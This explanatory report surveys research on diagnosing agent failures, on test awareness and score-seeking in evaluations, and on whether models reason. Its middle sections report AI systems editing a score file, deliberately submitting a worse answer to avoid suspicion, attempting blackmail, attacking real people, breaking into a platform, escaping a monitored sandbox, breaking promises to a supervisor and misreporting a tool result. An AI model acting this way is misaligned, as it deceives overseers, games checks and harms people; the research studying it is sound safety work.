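A further problem is that many very long tasks are collections of shorter ones. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Cotra points out that real software projects are harder to classify this way, since a month's work usually divides into parts that several people can do at once. If every large project divided cleanly, agents that could reliably finish 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project so precisely that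 nobody needs the wider context might take two months. Cotra's colleague Tom Cunningham has suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long it would take a large team instead of one person.

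## Finding where an agent's run went wrong

Kwa and colleagues read failed runs and sorted them by cause. The cause often lies earlier in the transcript than the last visible error. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an ordinary program usually raises an error where it fails, whereas an agent can carry on after a bad decision and show the effects many steps later.

Suppose an employee asks an agent to claim back a €400 hotel bill from 3 March and $60 for meals. The company's claims system rejects anything over $520.

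| Step | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the euro–dollar rate for 3 May | 1.20 |
| 2 | Multiplies 400 by 1.20 | $480 |
| 3 | Adds $60 for meals | $540 |
| 4 | Submits a claim for $540 | Rejected as over the limit |
| 5 | Tells the employee that the company won't cover the trip | Task failed |

The rate on 3 March was 1.10, so the right total was $500, which is within the limit. The agent's mistake was using the wrong date in step 1, and that call raised no error because 3 May is a valid date. Steps 2 to 4 were correct given the number the agent had, even though the only visible error was the rejection in step 4.

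*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of failed runs in which people labelled the step that caused the failure. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), always blaming the last step is correct for only 12.1% of Who&When's 58 hand-crafted runs.

### From a label to a cause

An investigator could work through the expense run as follows:

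1. Check each call and its parameters against the request. Step 1 asks for 3 May, but the bill is from 3 March.
2. Compare the values the agent reports with the tool results. The tool returned 1.20 and the agent used 1.20, so it copied the value correctly.
3. Label the error. This one is a wrong parameter, not an invented value or a slip in arithmetic.
4. Replace the suspect step and rerun from there. If the claim now goes through, the date made the difference.

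The first three steps produce a label, and only the fourth tests whether the labelled error caused the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a finished transcript can't be used to distinguish a cause from something that occurs alongside a failure. They cite a study of multi-agent systems in which failures to verify results were also frequent in successful runs. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) notes that strong agents may also repair an early mistake. A real error may therefore not affect the outcome.

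Reruns can identify more than one responsible step. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one replacement for it turns the failure into a success. In the expense run, either correcting the date in step 1 or changing the $480 in step 2 to $440 would do this. Who&When avoids the ambiguity by defining the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction changes the outcome, which here is step 1.

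Agents also choose their actions partly at random, so one successful rerun may be luck. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) therefore reruns an agent many times from each step, without correcting anything, and compares how often it fails. Steps before the mistake can also look responsible, because rerunning from them gives the agent a fresh attempt at the decision it got wrong. If only the third of five decisions matters and the agent gets it wrong 60% of the time, reruns from steps 1, 2 and 3 will all fail 60% of the time, while reruns from steps 4 and 5 keep the bad decision and always fail. Shah blames the latest step from which rerunning still makes a clear difference, which here is step 3.

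That rule finds the last chance to save the run, which may not be where the error began. If the expense agent sometimes rechecked the date before submitting, the rule would point to step 4.

Two errors can also cause a failure jointly. Suppose a run fails only if steps A and B both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time on a fresh attempt. The chance of failure is then:

- 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if the agent redoes both steps
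- 0.3 if it keeps one error and redoes the other step
- 1 if it keeps both errors

Keeping A's error raises the chance of failure by 0.21 if B is still open, and by 0.70 if B has already gone wrong. The average, 0.455, is A's Shapley value, or its share of the blame, and B's is the same. On a simulated case with these values, Shah's software estimated 0.44 and 0.45. Shah validated the method only on small simulated cases. The demonstrations used mock tools because rerunning a real refund would pay the customer twice.

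### Restoring the moment before the error

A rerun is a fair test only if everything except the replaced step stays the same. Pakhomov and Nijkamp checked this using a fixed program instead of a model, and tools that sometimes failed at random. They saved 24 states and restored each one five times. The five copies always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states didn't include the position in the random number sequence, and restoring it removed every difference. The final grade never changed, so comparing only outcomes would have missed the problem. Exact replay may be impossible with models that companies host, because their output can vary even with random token choice turned off.

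Correcting the text of a transcript is not enough if the error has changed files or a database. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which coding agents tried to fix a series of bugs in the same project. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started from a correct copy of the code each time, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier work.

### How well models find the faulty step

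Rerunning an agent is expensive, so developers often ask a language model to read the transcript and name the faulty step. In the original Who&When study, the best judges found the faulty step about 14% of the time. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. Five commercial models from 2026 found the right step 43% to 52% of the time on runs averaging nine steps, and 25% to 39% of the time on runs averaging 29 steps. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the longer runs but the right step in only 36%. The scores on the longer runs are all multiples of 1/28, so the test apparently had only 28 longer runs, too few for small differences between models to mean much.

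Researchers can get more reliable labels by creating the failures themselves. Who&When Pro's developers inserted one error into each of many successful runs and kept the 12,326 that then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). The cause is known in each case, but inserted errors may not resemble natural ones. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found that a simple word-based classifier identified the inserted error in all 311 runs of one agent, while GPT-4.1 identified 58.8% of the errors. The classifier scored each step separately, so it couldn't have checked a step against earlier ones and must have relied on the wording.

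Xu and Gao also used a collection with both inserted and natural errors. The table shows how often each method found the right step.

| Method | Inserted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier using the words of one step | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Classifier using Qwen3 8B's activations | 77.8% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% |

The activation classifier is the best method for inserted errors but does much worse than either language model on natural ones. Part of its drop from inserted to natural errors may come from the type of task, because all the coding failures were inserted and most of the failures in agent tasks were natural. On agent tasks alone, the drop was 8.5 points instead of 46.9, and a drop of 8.5 points could be due to chance.

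### Following one wrong argument to the answer

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, measured how often a single wrong value early in a run spoils the final answer. Thirteen models used simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. Most of the tools always return the same result for the same arguments, so a program can work out what a correct run should contain. Gurram's validator makes four checks:

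- **Tools (T).** The agent ran every required call.
- **Parameters (P).** Those calls ran with the right arguments.
- **State (S).** For tasks that change something, such as a calendar, the agent made exactly the right changes.
- **Answer (A).** The answer contains every required value, and each value it gives comes from the correct tool result, the request or a simple calculation.

A run counts as correct only if it passes every check that applies. Gurram compared the validator's verdicts with the majority verdict of three people on 85 runs and found 18 disagreements. The tool results supported the validator in 16 of these and the people in none. In eight of the 18, the agent had run no tool but described a plausible result. The people had compared answers with reference texts such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which describe a task without giving its answer.

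In the main experiment, seven models did the same tasks with and without an inserted error. After a model wrote its first call, the software changed one argument before running it, for instance from London to Manchester. Of 1,085 pairs of runs, 286 were wrong only with the inserted error and 47 were wrong only without it. The increase in the error rate was therefore:

(286 − 47) / 1,085 = 22.0 percentage points

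The error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%, but in many runs the model made no valid call that could carry the error forward. In the 376 pairs where the altered run's calls all executed cleanly, the rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. This comparison is less clean because it selects runs by what happened after the change.

The validator could exaggerate the effect, because a run with an altered argument fails the parameter check unless the agent repeats the call correctly. Of the 286 runs that went wrong, 157 failed that check first, but 135 of those 157 also gave answers with unsupported values. Excluding the other 22 would lower the estimate only to about 20 points.

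The choice of grader had a far larger effect. Gurram scored the same pairs in three other ways.

| Grader | Increase in errors, all pairs | Increase where calls ran cleanly |
|---|---|---|
| Validator | +22.0 points | +44.7 points |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | +4.6 | +13.6 |
| Majority of three model judges | +2.5 | +9.6 |
| Text match with the reference | −3.2 | −9.6 |

The three judges marked about two-thirds of the answers wrong whether or not the software had changed an argument. Text-match scores were even higher with the wrong argument, because an answer about the wrong city can still contain words from the reference. The judges saw only the uninformative reference texts, so we can't infer much from their poor performance about how well they would do if they saw the tool results.

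Some agents reported tool results without running any tool. In the runs with altered arguments, a conservative rule flagged no cases for GPT-4o or Qwen2.5 7B, but it flagged 38.5% of runs for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes 3 8B. This happened largely because the scaffold let a model write a tool call and a final answer in one response, then accepted the answer and ended the run before the call could execute. This early ending accounts for 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model obtained no tool result. Qwen2.5 14B called tools in 61% of its runs with this scaffold and in 93.5% with a standard function-calling interface.

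Fabrication can also make a model look robust. Altering an argument raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's error rate by only 0.6 points, because the model rarely ran a tool and was already wrong about 95% of the time. An earlier version of Gurram's paper counted this as the model rejecting 95% of the inserted errors. Gurram has since withdrawn that analysis and its estimate that errors spread with a probability of about 0.62. The models are mostly from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may not apply to current agents.

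### Failure labels on longer tasks

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) labelled failures that arose naturally as tasks got longer, whereas Gurram followed one known error. They tested GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on tasks involving websites, operating-system commands, databases and simulated robot arms, and lengthened the tasks by adding steps or joining several together. Success rates fell abruptly, at a different task length in each domain. With the robot arms, GPT-5 mini's success rate was 92.6% on the shortest tasks and fell to 40.7%, 25.9% and then 7.4% as the tasks got longer.

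A model judge gave each of the 1,995 failures one of seven labels:

- a problem with the environment, or a change in it that the agent missed
- a misunderstood or unclear instruction
- a false assumption
- a planning error
- catastrophic forgetting, in which the agent neglects an earlier constraint that is still in its text
- memory limitation, in which the information is no longer available
- history error accumulation, in which early mistakes build up

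To check the labels, Wang and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two experts labelled 40 failed runs, and their agreement beyond chance, measured by κ, was about 0.61. Two people would get this value if they agreed on 75% of cases when chance alone would give 36%, because (0.75 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36) is about 0.61. The model judge reached a κ of 0.84 with one human annotator. This is good agreement, but 40 runs are few for seven categories, and two annotators can agree on a label that doesn't identify the cause.

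Planning errors were the most common label in every domain, at 94.9% of failures with the robot arms, 79.3% with databases, 74.9% on the web and 36.7% with operating-system commands. Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks lengthen. However, they break the labels down by domain and model, not by task length, so these figures don't show how the mix of failures changes as tasks get longer.

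The label for accumulated errors appeared in only 0.1% of the operating-system failures and nowhere else, but Sinha and colleagues saw signs of self-conditioning on earlier errors in at least a fifth of the agent failures they read. The labelling rules may explain much of the difference. Wang and colleagues, in their published examples, label a failure by its immediate cause at the point where the run goes wrong. The expense run would get a label for the wrong date, but none to show that the error had spread through three further steps.

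### A tool result that the model ignored

A transcript can show that an agent misreported a tool's result without showing why. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated such a case in Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

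Comparing the answer with the tool result reveals the mismatch. The model might have miscopied the number, invented a result or trusted its own calculation over the tool's. To find out which, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder they had trained to describe activations in words. Its descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and returned to that number when it answered. Deception and an incorrect answer also appeared in the descriptions, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. The researchers therefore think the model registered the discrepancy as it answered and did not plan to deceive.

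Because these descriptions often contain invented details, the researchers checked the account with an attribution graph. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model processed the problem, before any tool had run. The model's final answer was influenced by both its own result and the tool's 492, but more strongly by its own.

The graph supports the account of where 491 came from. It is much weaker evidence about deception, because it traces the number and not the model's reason for not mentioning the tool. A further test would be to suppress the "ends with 91" features, which should make the model more likely to report 492 if the account is right.

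### From one answer to a whole run

Interpretability researchers have mostly explained single answers or short stretches of a run, partly because longer stretches take more work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, and an agent's run can be far longer. Describing only a sample of the tokens takes less work but can miss the important moment. In one of their tests, descriptions of 50 randomly chosen tokens often missed a thought that the model had openly written elsewhere in its response.

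Zheng and colleagues searched whole transcripts by training linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to recognize the faulty step in Who&When runs. With Qwen2.5 7B on the shorter runs, a probe identified the faulty step 47.6% of the time, while the model's own answers were correct at most 14.3% of the time. But the activations came from a model reading the transcript afterwards, not from the agent that made the mistake, so the probe may help locate an error without revealing what the agent was computing. Xu and Gao's results also suggest that such probes can rely partly on wording.

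An agent's run also includes steps outside the model. In the expense run, the model passed the wrong date to a currency tool, which returned 1.20, and the error reached the claims system three steps later. An attribution graph of the final message would lead back to the word "rejected" and perhaps to $540, but it wouldn't include the currency tool or the company's spending limit. The investigator would first need to trace the error through the transcript to step 1 and confirm it by rerunning. A graph of the token "May" might then show whether the model had misread the request or taken the month from somewhere else in its text.

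## How test awareness and score-seeking distort results

A test score is a good guide to ordinary use only if the model behaves much the same way in the test as it does elsewhere. A test-aware model recognizes the test and behaves differently because of it. A score-seeking model pursues the grader's approval instead of the task the user wants done. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

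Test awareness and score-seeking can occur separately. A model may recognize a well-known benchmark but work on it exactly as it would for a customer, in which case the score is still informative. A model that learned to please graders in training may also keep doing so in ordinary use, where there is no grader and its guesses about what one would want can mislead it.

### How each can raise or lower a score

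Both traits can push a score in either direction, as these invented examples show.

| | Score too high | Score too low |
|---|---|---|
| Test awareness | An agent double-checks a booking because it suspects a test, but skips the check for real customers | An agent hides a skill because it expects a strong result to bring restrictions |
| Score-seeking | An agent writes a program that works only on the inputs it expects the grader to try | An agent ignores part of a request because it wrongly guesses that the grader prefers something else |

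An agent that passes τ-bench by sending empty messages benefits from a flaw in the grader, whereas a score-seeking agent looks for such flaws. Gurnee and colleagues give an example of score-seeking in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In a safety audit, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score, but it edited the file containing the score instead of improving the system.

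Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Its score was lower than it could have been using those answers, but may still have been higher than the model could have earned honestly.

The main worry in safety tests is that a model behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested. A model can also act recklessly because it believes the people affected aren't real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a case from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. During a security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task.

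In simulated repeats of the test, the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. But it also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Its belief in a simulation therefore does little to excuse the attacks, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

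### Measuring awareness that a model doesn't state

Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but counting these statements misses any suspicion that a model doesn't write down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unstated awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 with a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words:

1. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in a transcript, leaving out tool calls.
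2. The autoencoder described the activation at each token.
3. An automatic judge decided whether each description referred to a test.
4. If at least one of the 50 did, they counted the transcript as test-aware.

Two of the researchers also labelled 186 descriptions by hand, and the judge agreed with them on 97%.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026), which announced the method, reports that Opus 4.6 showed test awareness by this measure on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The rate was 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, although it never said that it suspected a test. The rate was under 1% in real Claude.ai conversations that users had agreed to let Anthropic train on.

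The 50-token rule has a large effect on these percentages. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in 200, and its errors were independent, it would flag 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%, of transcripts in which the model had no suspicion. The low rate in real conversations makes errors this frequent unlikely in general, but they could be more common on text that looks like an exam.

The judge also counted descriptions such as "Consistent with swebench task format" as test awareness, but these may show only that the model recognized a familiar kind of problem, not that it suspected it was being tested. This is a particular concern for SWE-bench Verified, which is contaminated.

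The measure can also be too low. On a blackmail test, a 50-token sample missed some of the suspicions the model had openly written down.

Nobody can directly observe what a model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure of test awareness changed when the model's suspicion of being tested should have changed. They calculated the difference between the model's activations on a prompt stating that it was in a test and those on a similar control prompt. On all six evaluations they tried, measured awareness rose when they added this difference to the model's activations and fell when they subtracted it.

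They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For instance, a multiple-choice question about identifying a chemical compound from laboratory data became a casual message from someone who had just made the compound and wanted to know what it was. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. The rewrites left the system prompts unchanged, so some artificial details may have remained.

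These checks support using the measure to compare tests, but not to estimate the probability a model assigns to being in one. For example, a rate of 20% does not mean that the model puts that probability at 20%.

### Figures for Claude Mythos 5.2

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarizes the institute's tests of models before release. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs of one test. That figure includes any runs in which the model decided the situation was real or behaved no differently.

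*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's system card for the same model, which is the source of the other figure. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the model's internal states connected test awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

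| Model | Rate | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 26% | Coding problems with at least one sign of awareness in 50 descriptions |
| Opus 4.6 | Under 1% | Real conversations, by the same measure |
| Mythos 5.2, pre-release | 96% | Runs of one AISI test in which the model considered whether it was in an evaluation |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | Audit transcripts in which awareness seemed to shape a choice |

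The table therefore doesn't show that test awareness rose from 26% to 96%. As cheema points out, the 43% figure also doesn't show whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

### Suppressing awareness to see its effect

One way to test whether awareness of being tested affects a model's behavior is to suppress that awareness and compare the results. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported such an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used a blackmail scenario similar to Macar and colleagues', in which an executive plans to shut the model down. Using the J-lens, which shows the words an activation tends to make a model say, they found "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the prompt. They then removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments from the model's activations.

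| | Unaltered | With the directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Runs in which it attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

If the removal had no effect, the chance that all 13 blackmail attempts would occur in the altered runs would be less than 1 in 8,000. So the unaltered score of zero made the model look safer than it would be if it believed the situation was real. But the model still declined in 93% of the altered runs, typically reasoning that blackmail is wrong, so test awareness was only part of the reason for its good behaviour.

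Lost test awareness may not have caused all 13 attempts. The word "fake" also appeared in the lens when Opus 4.5 was reading fabricated search results and when Opus 4.6 was making up a software bug. Removing it could therefore weaken a model's ability to notice any kind of deception, including its own.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. The two organizations disagree about whether newer models did better on safety tests because of improved training or because they recognized the evaluation.

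### Setting the grader against the user

Agents may go to great lengths to find out how they will be scored. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and concluded in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

Usually, though, score-seeking is hard to see. If the grader rewards what the user wants, a model that cares only about the grader will behave exactly like one that cares about the user. Højmark and colleagues, a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore taught models that the two want different things:

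1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, claiming that OpenAI's automatic grader prefers one style of Python code and that users prefer another.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and compared the styles they used.

The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. Let R₁ be how often the model uses single quotes when it has learned that the grader prefers them and users don't, and R₂ how often it does so when it has learned the reverse. The measure is:

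gap = ln( R₁ / (1 − R₁) ) − ln( R₂ / (1 − R₂) )

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference, and a gap of zero means swapping the preferences made no difference. Using log-odds instead of percentages makes it easier to compare behaviors that are already very common or very rare.

The documents had to describe both the grader and the users because a model given information only about the grader might assume that users want what the grader wants. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership would approve of it, and adopted that style.

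The researchers trained these beliefs into the models because stating them in the prompt can reveal that the model is being tested. In one published example, a model chose the users' preference because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice. In another, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code in the users' style. Test awareness can hide score-seeking in such cases.

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please a known party. The method identified the right party in most cases. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks, perhaps because the original model already favoured the grader.

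They then tested four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew as training went on, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, which counts against the explanation that later versions had just become better at absorbing documents.

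The most striking result comes from a test of honesty, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the task. One set of documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other reversed this. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Training stage | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
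|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Before reading any documents, the late version already broke its promise at about the 87% rate shown in the table. Most of the effect therefore came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. If such a model recognized an honesty test, it could break few promises there even if it would break most of them elsewhere. In a second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports, the late version's behavior also depended more on what it believed the grader wanted.

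All the o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short tasks. The tested versions also lacked the safety training that the released o3 had. Training on the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. Both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate of broken promises, probably because they led it to reason about honesty in general.

### What evaluators can do

The most direct remedy for test awareness is to use realistic tasks. Opus 4.6 sometimes showed signs of recognizing SWE-bench Verified even though the benchmark's bugs come from real projects, so the format needs to look ordinary as well as the content. Rewriting a prompt can also make a problem easier or harder, so evaluators should check that any change in the score doesn't come from a change in difficulty.

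Reviewing transcripts can catch an agent that looks for the grader or writes about what the grader rewards, and software can do much of the reading. After Claude models reached real systems during security tests, Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. Claude found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. In those incidents, Claude had been told falsely that it was in a simulation without internet access, so evaluators should also check what their own instructions lead a model to believe.

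A reviewer can miss what an agent doesn't write down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening. In one AISI experiment described by 凤凰网, researchers asked Mythos 5.2 to leave a weakly protected simulated sandbox while a monitor checked only its actions. The model refused in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped without an alert 45% of the time, or in about 16% of all runs. OpenAI has found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when they know a monitor is watching.

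Asking the model afterwards whether it was in an evaluation takes fewer resources than reading its activations. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the model might work out the answer only when asked, or might not answer honestly.

Hidden checks help against score-seeking but do little about test awareness, because a model can recognize a test without knowing how the evaluator will score it. An evaluator can give a coding agent some of the tests and keep others where the agent can't access them. The hidden tests check the same requirements with different inputs. If patches pass the visible tests 90% of the time and the hidden ones 70% of the time, the visible score overstates how well the agent did the work. The gap alone doesn't prove score-seeking, since an honest programmer can also miss cases that the visible tests don't cover.

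Comparing similar tasks in tests and ordinary use addresses both test awareness and score-seeking. For example, an evaluator could measure how often an agent admits that a command failed, in a test and in real coding sessions of similar length and difficulty. However, real sessions rarely come with a known right answer, and serious misbehaviour may be too rare to appear in a small sample. Evaluators with access to a model's activations can also run the same test while suppressing the model's awareness of being tested, and publish both results, as Gurnee and colleagues did for blackmail.

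## Competing accounts of what the models are doing

Subbarao Kambhampati, Sébastien Bubeck and Melanie Mitchell agree that reasoning models get more answers right than earlier language models did, but they disagree about what produces those answers and how much that matters.

### Approximate retrieval

*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) describes what language models do as approximate retrieval. Unlike a database, which returns exactly what was stored in it, a model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word, mixing material from many training examples. Because this process can produce sentences that nobody has written before, the view is compatible with original output and would account for both the models' apparent creativity and their invented facts.

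Kambhampati predicted that if a model plans by resemblance to earlier examples, it should do worse when a puzzle gives its objects and actions unfamiliar names, even though the solution is the same. GPT-4 solved about 30% of the block-stacking problems that Kambhampati's group gave it, and its accuracy dropped sharply when the group disguised the names. Standard planning programs had no trouble with the disguised version. Newer models fit the prediction less well, since Gemini 3 Pro still did well on a disguised block-stacking task. However, the disguised puzzles have been public for years, so later models may have trained on similar ones.

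In *Position*, Kambhampati and colleagues also explain how training shapes reasoning models. Reinforcement learning rewards attempts whose final answers pass a program's check, which they describe as compiling the checker's signal into the model. This would explain the models' steady progress in mathematics and programming, where software can check answers. Kambhampati compares the intermediate text to mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory, which can work even if the words describe nothing. This comparison fits the finding that small models learned to solve mazes just as well from irrelevant traces. He told Quanta Magazine that the models are "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching.

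The comparison with mumbling fits easy problems better than hard ones. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, cut off the chains of thought of three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models at various points and made them answer immediately. Averaged over the cut points, the 32-billion-parameter model gave the right answer before it had appeared in the chain of thought on 53% of school problems in English, but on only 6% of AIME competition problems. Part of the difference arises because the model solves fewer AIME problems overall, but it also seems to need most of its text on hard problems.

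The content of the text can matter too. In Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's lookup problems, changing one written name usually led the model to the answer the new name implied. If writing the text only helped the model recall information, changing a name wouldn't have such a specific effect.

### Results and reasons

Bubeck, who works at OpenAI, thinks current models reason much as people do. His best evidence is that an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, in May 2026. It did so in a single attempt, without Lean, the software that checks formal proofs. If Bubeck is right, weaknesses like the collapse that Apple's researchers found should disappear as models improve, and he says this one already has. He thinks it is more productive to discuss what the models can do than whether they do it in the right way.

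The proof is strong evidence of ability, but outsiders can't check how closely the process resembled human reasoning. OpenAI released a rewritten summary of the chain of thought, which two human experts prepared using Codex, another OpenAI model, although Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the company had released the chain of thought itself. A summary written for human readers would look like human reasoning even if the raw text did not.

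Mitchell accepts that the models work and compares them to AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein shapes. Biologists use AlphaFold even though nobody fully understands the statistical associations it relies on. But Mitchell also wants models to be right for the right reasons, because people will use them in areas where nobody can check each answer. A model that relies on surface features can be expected to fail when those features no longer correlate with the right answer. This concern applies even to a model with a perfect score on an existing test, whatever anyone calls the process. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, similarly argues that a system should apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not people call that reasoning.

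### A range between steps and patterns

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, argue that a model can recognize patterns, reason step by step, or do something in between, depending on its training data. The result depends on how much earlier text the model needs to choose the next token. It can learn to work step by step if the last few tokens are enough, but has to recognize a pattern in the whole text if it needs most of it.

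Suppose that the last c tokens always determine which tokens can validly come next. Each sequence of c tokens is then a point in a de Bruijn graph, and arrows connect it to the sequences that adding a valid token can produce. With c = 3, adding D to "A B C" leads to "B C D". A chain of thought is a path through this graph, and a model that has learned every arrow can follow paths that were not in its training data.

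This makes learning efficient. Let E be the number of arrows and ε the share of paths that the training examples may fail to cover. If the examples are random paths, the expected number needed is:

examples needed ≤ E / ε

With 1,000 arrows, 20,000 examples are enough to cover 95% of the paths, even if there are billions of paths. An arrow that many paths use soon appears in the examples, and missing a rare one leaves few paths uncovered. Short examples can also be enough. In one family of graphs with c = 4 and a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the paths of at most nine steps together include every arrow, while the longest path has at least 388 steps.

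To test the idea, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, to solve equations. Some training solutions gave the new equation after every operation, such as "subtract 10 from both sides". Others listed only the operations.

| Training solutions | Accuracy | Share of right answers that followed a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| New equation after every operation | 97.3% | 0% |
| Operations only | 58.7% | 16.6% |
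| Answer only | 56.4% | Not applicable |

Listing the operations without the equations helped very little. Results were similar on stories about who knows where an object is. Models that restated each event and then the current situation were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 43.8% for models that wrote nearly as much but didn't give the full situation.

The researchers then replaced some of each model's operations with random ones, which the model could undo without changing the final answer. When each operation had a 20% chance of replacement, the model that wrote every equation solved 333 problems, and the one that listed only operations solved 473. The more faithful model was more fragile because it carried each disturbance into its later steps. Fragility to disturbances in the working can therefore be a sign that a model is using its steps, although researchers often treat fragility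 as a sign of pattern matching. This argument doesn't apply to a model that fails because somebody reworded the question.

Larger models also seem to work partly from recent text. Nadgir and colleagues limited Qwen3 14B to the question and its most recent tokens. It kept 75% of its normal accuracy with 70 tokens on school arithmetic and 400 on harder mathematics, although correct solutions typically ran to about 1,000 and 4,000 tokens, respectively. With the same number of tokens from random places, its accuracy fell almost to zero, but scattered tokens are hard for any reader to use.

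Kambhampati could accept most of this, since a model that chains learned transitions is arguably still combining remembered pieces. The theorems also address which valid paths a model can follow, but not how it finds the one that solves a new problem.

### Do people reason differently?

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) question the standard by which researchers judge models. They gave 46 models and 142 people short everyday scenarios, such as "The soup is on the table. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets ____", with the choices "warmer" and "colder". The right answer is "colder", since the soup isn't on the stove, but both people and models often got it wrong.

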